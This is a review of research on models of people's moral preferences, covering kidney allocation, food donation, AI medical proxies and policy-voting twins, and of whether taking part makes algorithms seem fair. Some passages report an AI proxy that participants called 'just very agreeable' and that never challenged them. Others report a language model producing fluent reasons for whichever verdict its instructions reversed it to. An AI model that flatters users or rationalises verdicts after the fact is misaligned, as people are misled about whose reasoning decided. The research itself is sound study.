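Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the patients' values on feature i, hᵢ is the curve for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve, as before. If every hᵢ is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. Omar's rule about dependents would appear as a curve that jumps between zero and one dependents and then stays level. The curves for the other features can also depend on the value of one feature, so that life years count for patients without dependents but hardly at all for patients with them.

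Cousins and colleagues proved that this form follows from a few assumptions about how people choose. The main ones are that the order of presentation doesn't matter, that a person's chance of choosing A over C is determined by their choices between A and B and between B and C, and that the effect of changing two features can be worked out from the effects of changing each alone. The last assumption can fail for a feature that determines which curves apply.

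For one person in Boerstler and colleagues' data, the learned curves showed that a first dependent mattered far more than a second, and that life years counted only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's held-out choices. A logistic model predicted 76% but showed neither pattern. A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, showed both patterns but predicted only 70%.

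Across all the real participants, the new models were at most one percentage point more accurate than the logistic ones. With the simulated decision-makers, the new models were 89% accurate and the logistic ones 85%. One reason may be that nearly every feature in the real data had only three possible values, such as zero, one or two dependents, which made a threshold hard to detect. Real waiting times and life expectancies vary much more. The curves also need a lot of data. The people in the two datasets gave an average of more than 300 usable answers each, several times as many as the food-donation participants.

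Even this more flexible model cannot capture the habit of ignoring small differences, because that habit can make a person's preferences circular. Suppose someone chooses the patient who has waited longer when the waiting times differ by more than three years, and otherwise chooses the patient who would gain more life years. Patient A has waited six years and would gain 10 life years, B has waited four and would gain 12, and C has waited two and would gain 14. This person prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C. The fitted two-stage models cannot reproduce all three choices, because they give each patient a fixed score. Cousins and colleagues recognise that real people sometimes choose in this way, and they ask whether a model that rules it out matches people's actual reasoning or an idealised version. Someone who was shown that their preferences were circular might prefer the idealised version.

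The priority model in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* represents where a person is indifferent and where their priorities conflict. The person could then check whether the model had learned these correctly. So far this is only a proposal.

### Do people prefer a model that reasons as they do?

No study appears to have asked people to choose between a linear model of themselves and a newer model that follows their rules more closely. Cousins and colleagues compared the accuracy of both kinds and say that user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust the newer kind.

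Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closest to asking the question directly in *Position*, using a survey of 150 Americans. They described three hypothetical systems of equal accuracy. The first could not explain itself. The other two explained themselves accurately, but the second reasoned in a way that could feel foreign and the third reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority chose the third in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. For driverless cars and kidney allocation, most people called accuracy essential. More than a quarter called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called this very desirable.

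The descriptions gave the third system an advantage, because few people would choose "foreign" reasoning over a thoughtful person's if both were equally accurate. The third system also resembled a sensible person in general, but P8 complained that AI would not think like P8, and a thoughtful, informed person might not either.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested actual advice, and its result was less encouraging for models that match people's reasoning. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. One adviser recommended the option the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on the competing value. The third used the person's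 values to argue for the opposite option.

People picked the first adviser 31% of the time, the second 29% and the third 40%. Matching reasons therefore made no detectable difference when the recommendation was the same. The researchers suggest that people asking for advice may want an alternative that still respects what they care about. But the study did not ask people what they would have done themselves, so the questionnaire might also have predicted some of their decisions wrongly. If it did, some people agreed with the "opposite" advice.

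When people considered giving the advisers new tasks, they no longer favored the third and had no clear preference among the three. Their willingness to use any adviser changed the most. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only be consulting an adviser and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks, so matching a person's values was not enough for an adviser to get permission to act.

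This experiment varied the values that an adviser appealed to, whereas the kidney interviewees differed from linear models mainly in how they combined facts. Omar might not care which value is cited to justify a model's choice, yet still object if the model gives weight to a third dependent. Some differences probably matter more than others. Keswani and colleagues' *Position* cites research on military medics, who would delegate triage to colleagues whose tolerance for personal risk differed from their own within professional limits. Medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured patients from their own group.

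### When a good prediction is enough

One objection is that a model should be judged by its results. *Position* quotes a version of this view, that trust in AI should rest mainly on "its objective performance". Cousins and colleagues accept this view for online recommendations. If a service suggests films that someone enjoys, it hardly matters whether its calculation resembles their thinking.

The argument can extend to some moral decisions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. after a donor died in a car crash. He had only minutes to choose which patient would receive the kidney. A model that accurately predicted what he would choose when rested could warn him that he was about to depart from his usual judgement. He would not have time to study its curves, and he could ignore the warning. Similarly, if an organisation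 uses people's models only to count votes, a model that always votes as its owner would is adequate, however it arrives at the vote.

Omar's model fails on a particular kind of case, so it does not always predict his choice. If the patients at the top of a real waiting list mostly have dependents and have waited for years, its errors will be more common there than in the test. Kidney allocation also has no agreed right answer that could later expose an error. The surgeon would notice a strange recommendation because he is making the decision himself, but a person whose model is used to vote in their absence would not. That person has to rely on inspecting the model beforehand, which is why Cousins and colleagues think a faithful process matters most in areas like kidney allocation.

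A faithful model is also easier to correct. If Omar decides that six years is too long to wait, he can move the step in the curve to five. In the linear model, he could only raise the weight on every year of waiting, including the early years that he thinks should not count. Even a model that predicted every choice perfectly would not have been enough for someone like R2 in the food-donation study, who wanted policy to start from principles.

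## Models that learn from a person's explanations as well as their choices

Omar's rule, which the linear model missed, was that it matters whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many. He could have stated this in a sentence, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read that sentence and apply it to the next pair of patients.

Researchers can ask a person to judge a few examples and explain each judgement. A language model then receives the judgements and explanations as text, together with a new case, and predicts how the person would judge it. This differs from a learned model, in which an algorithm estimates weights, and from an explicit-rule model, in which someone writes down scores. People can mention considerations that the designers did not include in the list of features, but they have no graph of weights to show how much each of their reasons counts.

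### How a conversation becomes a model

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system of this kind at the University of Waterloo. It produces a reward model, which scores an AI agent's behaviour so that the agent can learn to act as the person wants. Their running example is a computer game on a six-by-six grid. Four agents each own an orchard in one quarter of the grid and earn rewards for picking apples, but not for collecting garbage. The person watches the blue agent and says whether it behaves respectfully.

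The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded runs of the game into a few clusters of similar runs. It shows the person the run nearest the centre of each cluster, so a handful of examples covers very different behaviour. After each run, the person writes one to three sentences on whether the agent acted respectfully and why.

The language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and lists others to consider. If someone objected whenever the blue agent left its own orchard, the model would guess that the person cares about the agent staying at home. The alternatives might be whether the agent picks up garbage or takes its neighbours' apples. The person says whether the guess is right and whether the alternatives matter. Anyone who has changed their mind can go back and explain the first runs again.

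Next, the system looks for the cases it finds hardest. The language model judges a separate pool of runs and gives each a probability of being "respectful" and of being "disrespectful". As Blair and colleagues later wrote it,

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|.

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. The person explains the most uncertain run, and the system adds the explanation to its record and searches the pool again. In principle, this continues until no run in the pool is too uncertain. In the studies, participants did this only once, to save time.

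To judge a new run, the system sends the language model a prompt with six parts:

- a description of the game and of the text symbols that stand for agents, apples and garbage
- what the person said in the dialogue
- the task, which is to predict whether the behaviour fits this person's definition
- the new run, drawn in those symbols
- an encouragement to reason step by step before answering
- the format of the answer

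The language model never changes. All its information about the person is in the prompt, and when the person's explanations don't cover a case, it has to rely on its general training.

### Accuracy against models trained on labels alone

Blair and colleagues tested the system on 21 people in the orchard game and nine with the driverless-car dilemmas from Moral Machine. All 30 came from the university, and none was older than 39. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average for the orchards and 18 for the cars. Afterwards, each person labelled 50 cases. The researchers used 30 of these labels to train neural networks for comparison and the other 20 to test every model. The language model had worked from only four examples per person in the orchard study and six in the car study.

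| | Orchards (21 people) | Driverless cars (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The orchard figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful runs, so that a model giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

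The full dialogue improved the language model by nine points in the orchard study (p = 0.002) and by 12 points in the car study (with a margin of 4 to 27). Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But people labelled the test cases after the dialogue, when the system's suggestions had changed some of their definitions. The version given only their first explanations did not include those changes, so it may have lost points for correctly describing views they no longer held.

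In the orchard study, models given four examples and a conversation with the person did better than models trained on 30 labels. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, probably because people meant different things by "respect". Their explanations mentioned 12 features, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. Some of the features concerned the order of events, such as whether the agent picked up garbage before taking an apple. When a person states such a pattern in conversation, the model doesn't have to infer it from labels.

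In the car study, by contrast, the networks did better on average than the dialogue system, although a figure caption in the 2024 paper states that the dialogue system consistently did better. But the networks had five times as many examples, and they received each dilemma as 26 ready-made numbers, including counts of each type of character. When Blair and colleagues gave them pictures instead, the networks trained on one person's labels averaged 67%, about the same as the language model.

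The pooled network, a single model of the whole group, predicted people's choices better than a language model did after 18 minutes of conversation with each person. When people largely agree, a personal model has to be very accurate to beat the group's average.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) restate the algorithm formally and report the same results from the same 30 people, so this follow-up adds no new evidence. They acknowledge that their participants were rather alike and that consulting a language model for every judgement is expensive when an agent needs a lot of training. The follow-up names gpt-3.5 as the language model, whereas the earlier paper names GPT-4 Turbo for the dialogue. Both models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher.

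### What the participants said about being understood

After the labelling, an interviewer asked each person whether they had given the system a good understanding of how they decided. Most people in the car study felt able to explain their decisions. P6 and P7 had relied on intuition in hard cases, and P7 described going by "first instinct" or "vibes" three or four times.

In the orchard study, people talked mostly about how their definitions had changed. Many had begun with a simple idea, such as keeping to one's own orchard. The system's suggestions led P3 and P20 to think about respect in new ways and helped P13 and P18 narrow down what they cared about, while P19 kept the original view. As with the shift workers, it is hard to tell whether these people discovered a view, formed one, or adopted one from the system, since it had named the alternatives for them.

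Some people in the car study also changed their approach as they saw more cases. P3 realised that they needed new factors when the first ones were equal between the groups, whereas P2's rules "remained consistent throughout". Most of the cases came after the dialogue had ended, so P3's model may never have included the new tie-breakers. A model built from a person's explanations can therefore become outdated within an hour.

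Participants never saw how the finished model judged a new case, so they could not say whether it represented them. The closest they came to recognizing themselves in the model was halfway through, when they confirmed or corrected the guess about their reasons. Blair and colleagues don't report how often the guess was right. Seven of the 21 people in the orchard study and one of the nine in the car study chose to explain their first examples again. The rest may have been satisfied or just wanted to move on.

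People can also find the questions useful regardless of their opinion of a model built on the answers. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, participants tried five algorithm-assisted ways of stating what they wanted from a treatment. Of the 119 who answered the question, 85 agreed that the methods had helped them become aware of their preferences. This is a reason to ask such questions, but it does not show that an algorithm has interpreted the answers correctly.

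### People who saw a model decide for them

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) did show people the model's verdicts. They invited 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI proxy that might one day speak for them if they could no longer make their own medical decisions. Most had experienced life-limiting illness, either their own or that of someone close to them.

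Each person first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life while relatives disagreed. In each, they recorded whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and why. After answering, they saw the proxy's recommendation and reasons, which GPT-4o had written. They said whether they agreed and what it had missed, and the system used their latest answers in the next round.

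Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the proxy in 65 of 75 cases (87%). The proxy looks less impressive when its recommendations are compared with the choices people had just made.

| | Person said the proxy was right | Person said it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy recommended what the person had chosen | 56 | 0 |
| Proxy recommended the opposite | 9 | 10 |

The proxy correctly predicted people's own choices 75% of the time. Always guessing the group's majority choice in each scenario would have been right in 53 cases, three fewer than the proxy. The majority choice is known only after people have chosen, but the comparison suggests that the personal information added little to the accuracy.

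The nine cases in which people accepted the opposite of their own choice surprised the researchers, who think the detailed reasoning led people to reconsider. They may have had good reason to, since the proxy could have reminded them of a goal they had stated half an hour earlier and then overlooked. They may also have deferred to the proxy, much as people sometimes defend moral opinions they never gave. Or they may have been nearly undecided. P8 disliked the yes-or-no format because either answer would have come with conditions, and P15 would have preferred the proxy to show something like 60% yes and 40% no. The researchers did not ask participants again a week later, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

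Several people said they felt represented, and they credited the proxy's wording as much as its verdict. P6 said she did not know how to speak for herself, but the proxy gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". P2 thought it had captured her outlook on life once she had entered her priorities. But P14, whose choices it had matched in all five scenarios, called it "just very agreeable" and wanted it to challenge him. P13 also said it had followed what he wanted and never said no.

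Participants' trust in the proxy depended on more than whether it agreed with them. P4 trusted the proxy because she had trained it, but the proxy had once recommended resuscitation after she had refused it. Her confidence would depend on how often, thoroughly and recently she had tested the proxy, and she also wanted a human witness. P12 would rather have the proxy decide than a doctor, or relatives who wanted her to live no matter what. P7 agreed with the proxy in four scenarios but still thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a machine.

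The study involved 15 people in one session, with fairly clear-cut scenarios and a proxy that the researchers had introduced as personal. Sim and colleagues accept that this introduction may have raised people's trust. The study had no decoy, so it can't show whether P6 would have felt that a stranger's proxy put her feelings into words equally well.

### People who judged a description

Other evidence comes from people who have only read about such a model. The patient preference predictor was first proposed as an algorithm that would use surveys to work out what people of a patient's age, sex and other characteristics usually want. In an earlier survey of 1,169 hospital patients, nearly 80% said they would want doctors and families to use such a predictor if it made the families' guesses more accurate. These patients were approving a hypothetical tool that was based on other people's preferences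 and whose benefit was stated in advance.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend predicting a patient's preferences with a language model trained further on the patient's own writings and records. They have not finished their prototype. A Swiss prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used other machine-learning methods and survey data from 1,811 people. Earp and colleagues report that its accuracy reached 70.6%, as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misjudged patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues also promise findings on how accurate such a tool would have to be before patients and relatives would use it. The 70.6% figure measures how well an algorithm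 predicts answers, not what people think of the predictions.

Research on AI delegates that vote on a person's behalf has the same gap between accuracy and approval. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained language models to act as "digital twins" of Brazilian volunteers. Before the 2022 presidential election, the volunteers had compared pairs of policies from a list of 67 taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The twins predicted the volunteers' other choices more accurately than a rule that always picks the policy of the candidate on the person's political side, so they had learned something about these people beyond their party. The test did not show whether the volunteers would let a twin vote for them.

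### Credit and blame for what a personal model produces

If a person's model acts for them, other people have to decide how responsible that person is for the result. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) put a version of this question to 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Everyone read about Robin, a fictional blogger who skims a post and publishes it. Robin had written the post without a language model, with a standard one, or with one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

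| Extra points for Robin with the personal model, compared with the standard one | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 14.3 | 1.8 |
| US | 17.6 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | 17.6 | 3.7 |
| China | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The extra credit was statistically clear in every country except China. In the three countries with usable data on the handwritten post, Robin got about as much credit for the personal model's work as for writing by hand. Blame hardly depended on the type of model. The difference in China was barely significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for people's experience with technology and attitudes toward it. British participants also blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using any language model than for using none.

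These results have limited bearing on moral decisions. Participants judged a stranger and never saw a model of themselves, and the model wrote a blog post rather than choosing between patients. Robin could also have read the post carefully before publishing it, and several participants blamed Robin for not doing so. Someone whose model votes in their absence on who gets a kidney cannot check the decision first. The results do suggest that observers treat a personal model's good work as partly the person's own, because it draws on that person's past effort. Ruth might therefore get credit for a wise decision by a model of her. The results do not show whether people would blame her for a cruel one, because she would not have been careless as Robin was.

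### Do stated reasons make an endorsement better founded?

A person's explanations can correct a wrong inference that a model would draw from their choices alone. In Sim and colleagues' study, P1 wanted resuscitation in four of the five scenarios. She thought that it rarely works, but she wanted the doctors to try so that her children would not feel guilty. A model given only her answers would probably infer that she wants to live as long as possible. These two motives could lead to opposite decisions about whether to keep her on a ventilator for months while her children watched. If a proxy added "because you want to spare your children guilt" to its answer, P1 could approve the reason as well as the decision.

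Written reasons also let people object more specifically. When participants in Sim and colleagues' study disagreed with the proxy, they could name what it had overlooked, such as the family's feelings, the cost or a realistic chance of recovery, and enter it for the next round. The shift workers had no comparable way to add what their model had missed.

A language model can write a good reason for almost any verdict. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a language model read a written profile of a voter, then voted on a policy and gave a reason. The researchers instructed it to act either as the voter's delegate or as a trustee who looks after long-term interests. For some voters, changing the instruction reversed the vote, and the reason changed to match. A voter who saw only one of the two reasons might have been satisfied with it.

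A proxy that has read a person's own explanations has a further advantage, because it can repeat the person's phrases whether or not the considerations behind them determined the verdict. Starke and Jox raised a related objection to personalised predictors, arguing that a language model cannot grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understanding" means. The patient can find out whether a stated reason affected the verdict without settling that question.

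Suppose a model built from Ruth's explanations chooses patient A, who has dependents, over patient B, who would gain more life years, and gives A's dependents as the reason. Ruth can remove the dependents and ask again. Nothing she has told the model now favours A, so if it still picks A and gives a new reason, the dependents did not decide the first case. A researcher could also show her the right verdict with a stranger's reasons. If she approves of those as readily as the model's, her approval is weak evidence that the model reasons as she does.

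None of the studies here ran either test. Sim and colleagues' results show that people sometimes accept a verdict they had just rejected once they are given reasons for it. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found that matching a person's values in the explanation did not make an adviser more popular, so sounding like the person may be less persuasive than feared. Reasons make a model easier to correct, but it is not yet clear that a person's agreement with them is better evidence than agreement with a graph of weights.

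*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* takes the stricter view that even an accurate prediction differs in kind from a preference that the patient has formed, thought over and authorised for later use. Ballantyne and Style, two commentators whom Earp and colleagues cite, have proposed addressing this difference by having the model draft the patient's advance directive, the document that records their wishes. The patient would edit and approve the draft while still able to. The directive's authority would then come from the patient's approval, and the prediction would only save work. But a fluent draft might lead patients to approve a choice they would not have made unprompted, as may have happened in those nine cases. Patients should therefore write down their own answer before they read the model's, as Sim and colleagues' participants did, so that they can see where the two differ.

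## Whether taking part makes the algorithm seem fair and legitimate

A person who approves of their own model has judged only one part of the algorithm that will make the decisions. Organisations that invite people to help build an algorithm usually hope those people will come to trust all of it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found 16 organisations whose guidance links involving stakeholders to greater public understanding and trust. One of them, the research institute Data & Society, says that "people trust processes they understand and influence". The interviews at 412 Food Rescue support this view, but controlled experiments support only parts of it.

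### Why a fair procedure might win acceptance

Research on procedural justice began when psychologists found that people can judge the same result fair or unfair depending on the procedure behind it. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker explained this by how much control people have. *Process control* is influence over the evidence and rules that a decision-maker uses, and *outcome control* is the power to appeal against a decision or change it afterwards. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applied both ideas to algorithms. Ruth would have process control if she could make a hospital's algorithm count time on the waiting list, and outcome control if she could get a particular decision about a kidney reversed.

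People want control over a decision partly to get a better result, but they also value having a say when it cannot help them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a 1990 study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which having a voice made people judge a decision fairer even when it came too late to change anything. On this account, being heard shows people that those in charge respect them. An organisation would have to give people some control if they want it for the sake of results, but if they mainly want to be heard, it could satisfy them by listening politely without changing its plans.

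Explanations may matter for similar reasons. Lee and colleagues report that employees thought layoffs were fairer when the employer explained how it had chosen whom to dismiss. An explanation lets people check whether they accept the rule, and making the effort to give one can come across as respectful. However, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that explanations may do little to give a voice to people who cannot contest the decision.

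The theory's boldest claim is that people will accept a bad result more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which procedure mattered most to people with unfavourable results. Praise from people who have not yet lost anything under a procedure is therefore a weak test of it.

### Believing in an authority and its right to decide

Interviews can show whether people believe an algorithm has the right to decide, but not whether they are correct. In a footnote to the food-donation study, Lee and colleagues define legitimacy in both senses. They begin with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that people lend prestige to those who exercise authority, which concerns what people believe. They then call a policy legitimate when the people under it have good reason to support it, which depends on how good the reasons are.

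The difference matters at 412 Food Rescue because the clients who eat the food took no part. Even if every participant had accepted the algorithm's right to distribute donations, that would not show that the clients had authorised anyone to decide for them. Conversely, an elected council might have the right to set a rule for allocating school places, but parents might still resent the rule and deny that the council had the right to make it.

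People's behaviour doesn't reveal what they believe either. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 US job seekers about AI in hiring. On average, the job seekers rated its legitimacy at 2.85 out of 5, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply, presumably because they needed a job.

### What participants said at 412 Food Rescue

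In the last session of the food-donation study, each participant compared graphs of their own model with the average model for each stakeholder group. They then used the combined algorithm's recommendations to place some donations. Afterwards, a researcher interviewed them for half an hour about how taking part had affected their attitudes to algorithms and the charity.

All participants said that the charity's concern for fairness, its openness to new ideas and its inclusion of several groups had made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in both the algorithm and the charity. Six liked that other people's views had widened the assumptions of the staff and developers. V3, a volunteer, called the result "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk trying to figure it out". R1, from a recipient organisation, thought the algorithm would be fair only if it averaged everyone's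 views, because her own model reflected only her experience.

Eight people also became more sympathetic to the charity. Four of them had discovered how hard the decisions were, and some of those four were thankful for the staff's work. Four people felt more motivated to get involved, for example by volunteering more or accepting more donations. This goodwill is useful to a charity, but people can sympathize with its staff and still think its algorithm is unfair.

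Most reactions to other people's models were positive. Eight participants found it reassuring that everyone shared certain principles, such as favouring areas with more poverty and less access to fresh food. The groups differed mainly in how they weighted the features. Staff gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation, while donors, recipients and volunteers weighted everything except an organisation's size about equally. Three people were pleased to see such differences, and V4, a volunteer, said "this is the point of democracy".

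The volunteers' models varied widely and on average gave travel time less weight than F2, a staff member, expected. She had assumed that volunteers cared a great deal about short trips, and suspected she had heard mostly from the people who complained. The staff also found that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others larger ones, although they all placed donations for the same charity.

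The two most striking accounts of trust had little to do with including several groups. V1, the volunteer who had changed position on the size of organisations, had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions. By the end of the third session, V1 trusted it "wholeheartedly", after seeing the work that went into the two models and how well they performed. V1 had not yet tried the combined algorithm, so this looks more like trust in a predictor that had performed well than approval of a collective procedure.

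D2, a donor, thought the final algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. He said he would judge other algorithms by "how it was developed and who's behind it". That is a sensible standard, but his trust depended on particular people. If the charity handed the same algorithm to a software company, D2 would lose his reason for thinking it fair.

### V6: a fair algorithm from an organisation she trusted less

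V6, a volunteer, found an algorithm based on many people's knowledge more trustworthy than one the charity had built "in a closed bubble". But the average models showed that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She concluded that the staff believed in different principles, so she trusted the charity less.

Her own model had taken a lot of work, and she was also unsure whether the other participants had been "thoughtful enough to really put the effort into their models". She still called the algorithm fair because people had created it together, and she trusted it, though she was glad that a human would make the final decision. She hoped the staff would notice how their own views differed from other people's and perhaps reconsider.

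V6's case shows that openness can reduce trust for a good reason. She learned something new about the charity from the staff's models and changed her opinion of it. An organisation that wanted only to be trusted would have done better to hide those models from her. She also said that she might volunteer more, so her lower trust did not mean that she wanted to leave.

But V6 may have judged the staff too harshly. F3, a staff member, had put equity first in her written rules, although she eventually chose her learned model. If the researchers had also shown V6 those rules, she might have seen that F3 shared her principles but had to get the food delivered by six o'clock.

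### What the interviews cannot separate

Lee and colleagues conclude that taking part improved procedural fairness. Their interviews are good evidence that participants felt this way, but not that taking part was the cause, because nobody outside the project judged the same algorithm. The participants may have just liked its recommendations. They had volunteered to help a charity that most of them presumably liked already. They had also worked with the research team for up to a year, which would make it awkward to tell an interviewer that the result was unfair. The interviewers also asked how taking part had influenced them, which assumes that it had.

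*The Fairness Fair* (2023) raises two further possibilities. One is the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value things more when they helped make them. The other is cognitive dissonance, which here would be the discomfort participants feel if they have spent many hours on something they consider unfair. Either could make participants rate the algorithm more highly even if it is no fairer.

The charity had not yet started using the algorithm, so nobody had lost a delivery because of it. The interviews therefore could not show whether taking part helps people accept a result that goes against them.

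A better test would have three groups judge the same recommendations. The first group would hear nothing about how the algorithm was built, the second would hear that stakeholders had built it, and the third would build models for it themselves. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of knowing that other people took part, and comparing the last two would show the effect of taking part oneself. An outsider could appreciate much of what the participants praised, such as including several groups, just as well. No experiment appears to have made this comparison for models learned from people's moral choices, but several have tested parts of it.

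### Dividing snacks with an algorithm

In a 2019 laboratory study of procedural justice, Lee and colleagues had 71 people in 23 groups divide drinks, crisps, chocolate and other food, which they kept afterwards. Each person spread points over the items to show how much they wanted each one. Spliddit, a website that uses fair-division algorithms, then allocated the items.

Participants rated the fairness of the allocation three times on a seven-point scale. They gave the first rating as soon as they saw the result and the second after an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's points. They gave the third after a chance to change the allocation, first on their own screens and then together in a discussion. The averages below combine two subgroups that the study reports separately, people who initially thought the result fair and people who did not.

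| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 7 | First result | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| The whole group's division | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Reporting the subgroups separately makes the improvement look larger. The rating rose from 3.6 to 5.2 among people who had been dissatisfied with their own share. But people who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one next time, whatever happens in between. The combined averages avoid this problem and still show a clear rise at the last stage.

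The explanation had mixed effects, because explaining an algorithm makes it look fair only if people like what they learn. Some people had felt sorry for a group member who received unappealing items, and were relieved to see that this person had wanted them. Others discovered that their own share was worth fewer points than everyone else's.

Only five of the 23 groups changed the allocation, but all of them considered it fair once they had had the chance to change it. Seventeen people said that trying alternatives had made them realise the algorithm's result might be the best available. Others valued the conversation. One participant had already given the algorithm his preferences in points, yet complained, "I never got to tell them what I want." Some people might feel the same after answering 50 pairwise comparisons, however accurate the resulting model is.

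The study cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of talking, because the groups first talked at the stage when they could change the result. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, and no comparison group rated the allocation three times without gaining control. Sharing out snacks among people in the same room is also very different from deciding which neighbourhood gets food.

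When participants saw how their points had led to the allocation, 42 felt responsible for the outcome and rated it fairer. Twelve concluded that any unsatisfactory result was the participants' fault, not the algorithm's. This is worrying for anyone who builds models from people's own answers, because a food-donation participant whose model voted for the wrong pantry might similarly blame careless answers when the formula was at fault.

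### Being heard and then losing

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when they have a say in a decision but it goes against them. The 181 US participants voted on three policies, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers made sure that every decision participants saw went against them.

About half the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views. About half, including some of those interviewed, could explore an interactive chart of other people's positions and listen to recordings of their experiences. A language model had estimated those positions from the interviews, and its estimates matched the interviewees' own stated positions 82% of the time on average.

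The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on their trust in the decision or their willingness to abide by it. Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was reached by 0.77.

For people who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made them feel more invested, so they reacted worse when the decision went against them. One interviewee said that if the vote had gone their way, "they must have listened", but that after losing they would not feel heard. If this explanation is right, asking people for their views without acting on them can make a loss harder to accept.

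The interviewed participants were those who came back a week later for a second session, whereas the researchers recruited the others separately for that session, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The difference in the chart's effect on trust was also only moderately clear (p = 0.04) and was one of many results the study examined. But the experiment tested people who lost, which the food-donation study could not do.

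In that study, participants both built models and saw other people's, so either could have shaped their attitudes. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that seeing others' views may matter at least as much as expressing one's own. The chart let people hear why others disagreed with them, whereas V6 saw only the staff's weights and had to guess the reasons.

### Control over results, and the view from outside

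Experiments that give people control over an algorithm's output have found more consistent effects. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 180 people decided whether to rely on a model's predictions. Of those who could adjust the predictions within limits, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Showing people how the model worked made no clear difference (63.9% compared with 60.2%). These figures measure reliance on the model, not whether people thought it was fair.

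In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each job seeker made eight choices between hypothetical hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision with help from AI | 27.2 |
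| Rejected applicants can have a human review their case | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decisions | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

People valued the right to a human review about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. This fits the idea that people value a right of appeal partly because it shows them respect. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that applicants may also doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many errors.

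None of these job seekers had helped to design anything, and it is not clear that people value participation by others very highly. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two survey experiments in which more than 3,000 people in Germany chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer risk. They were willing to give up stakeholder involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 US adults about proposals to use algorithms in government. People preferred systems that offered explanations, notice, a hearing and human involvement. Haim and Yogev had also expected stakeholder engagement to help, but do not include it in their summary of people's preferences.

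A charity therefore cannot assume that building its algorithm with 23 people will make its other donors and volunteers approve of it. They may care more about whether the food arrives and what they can do if it does not.

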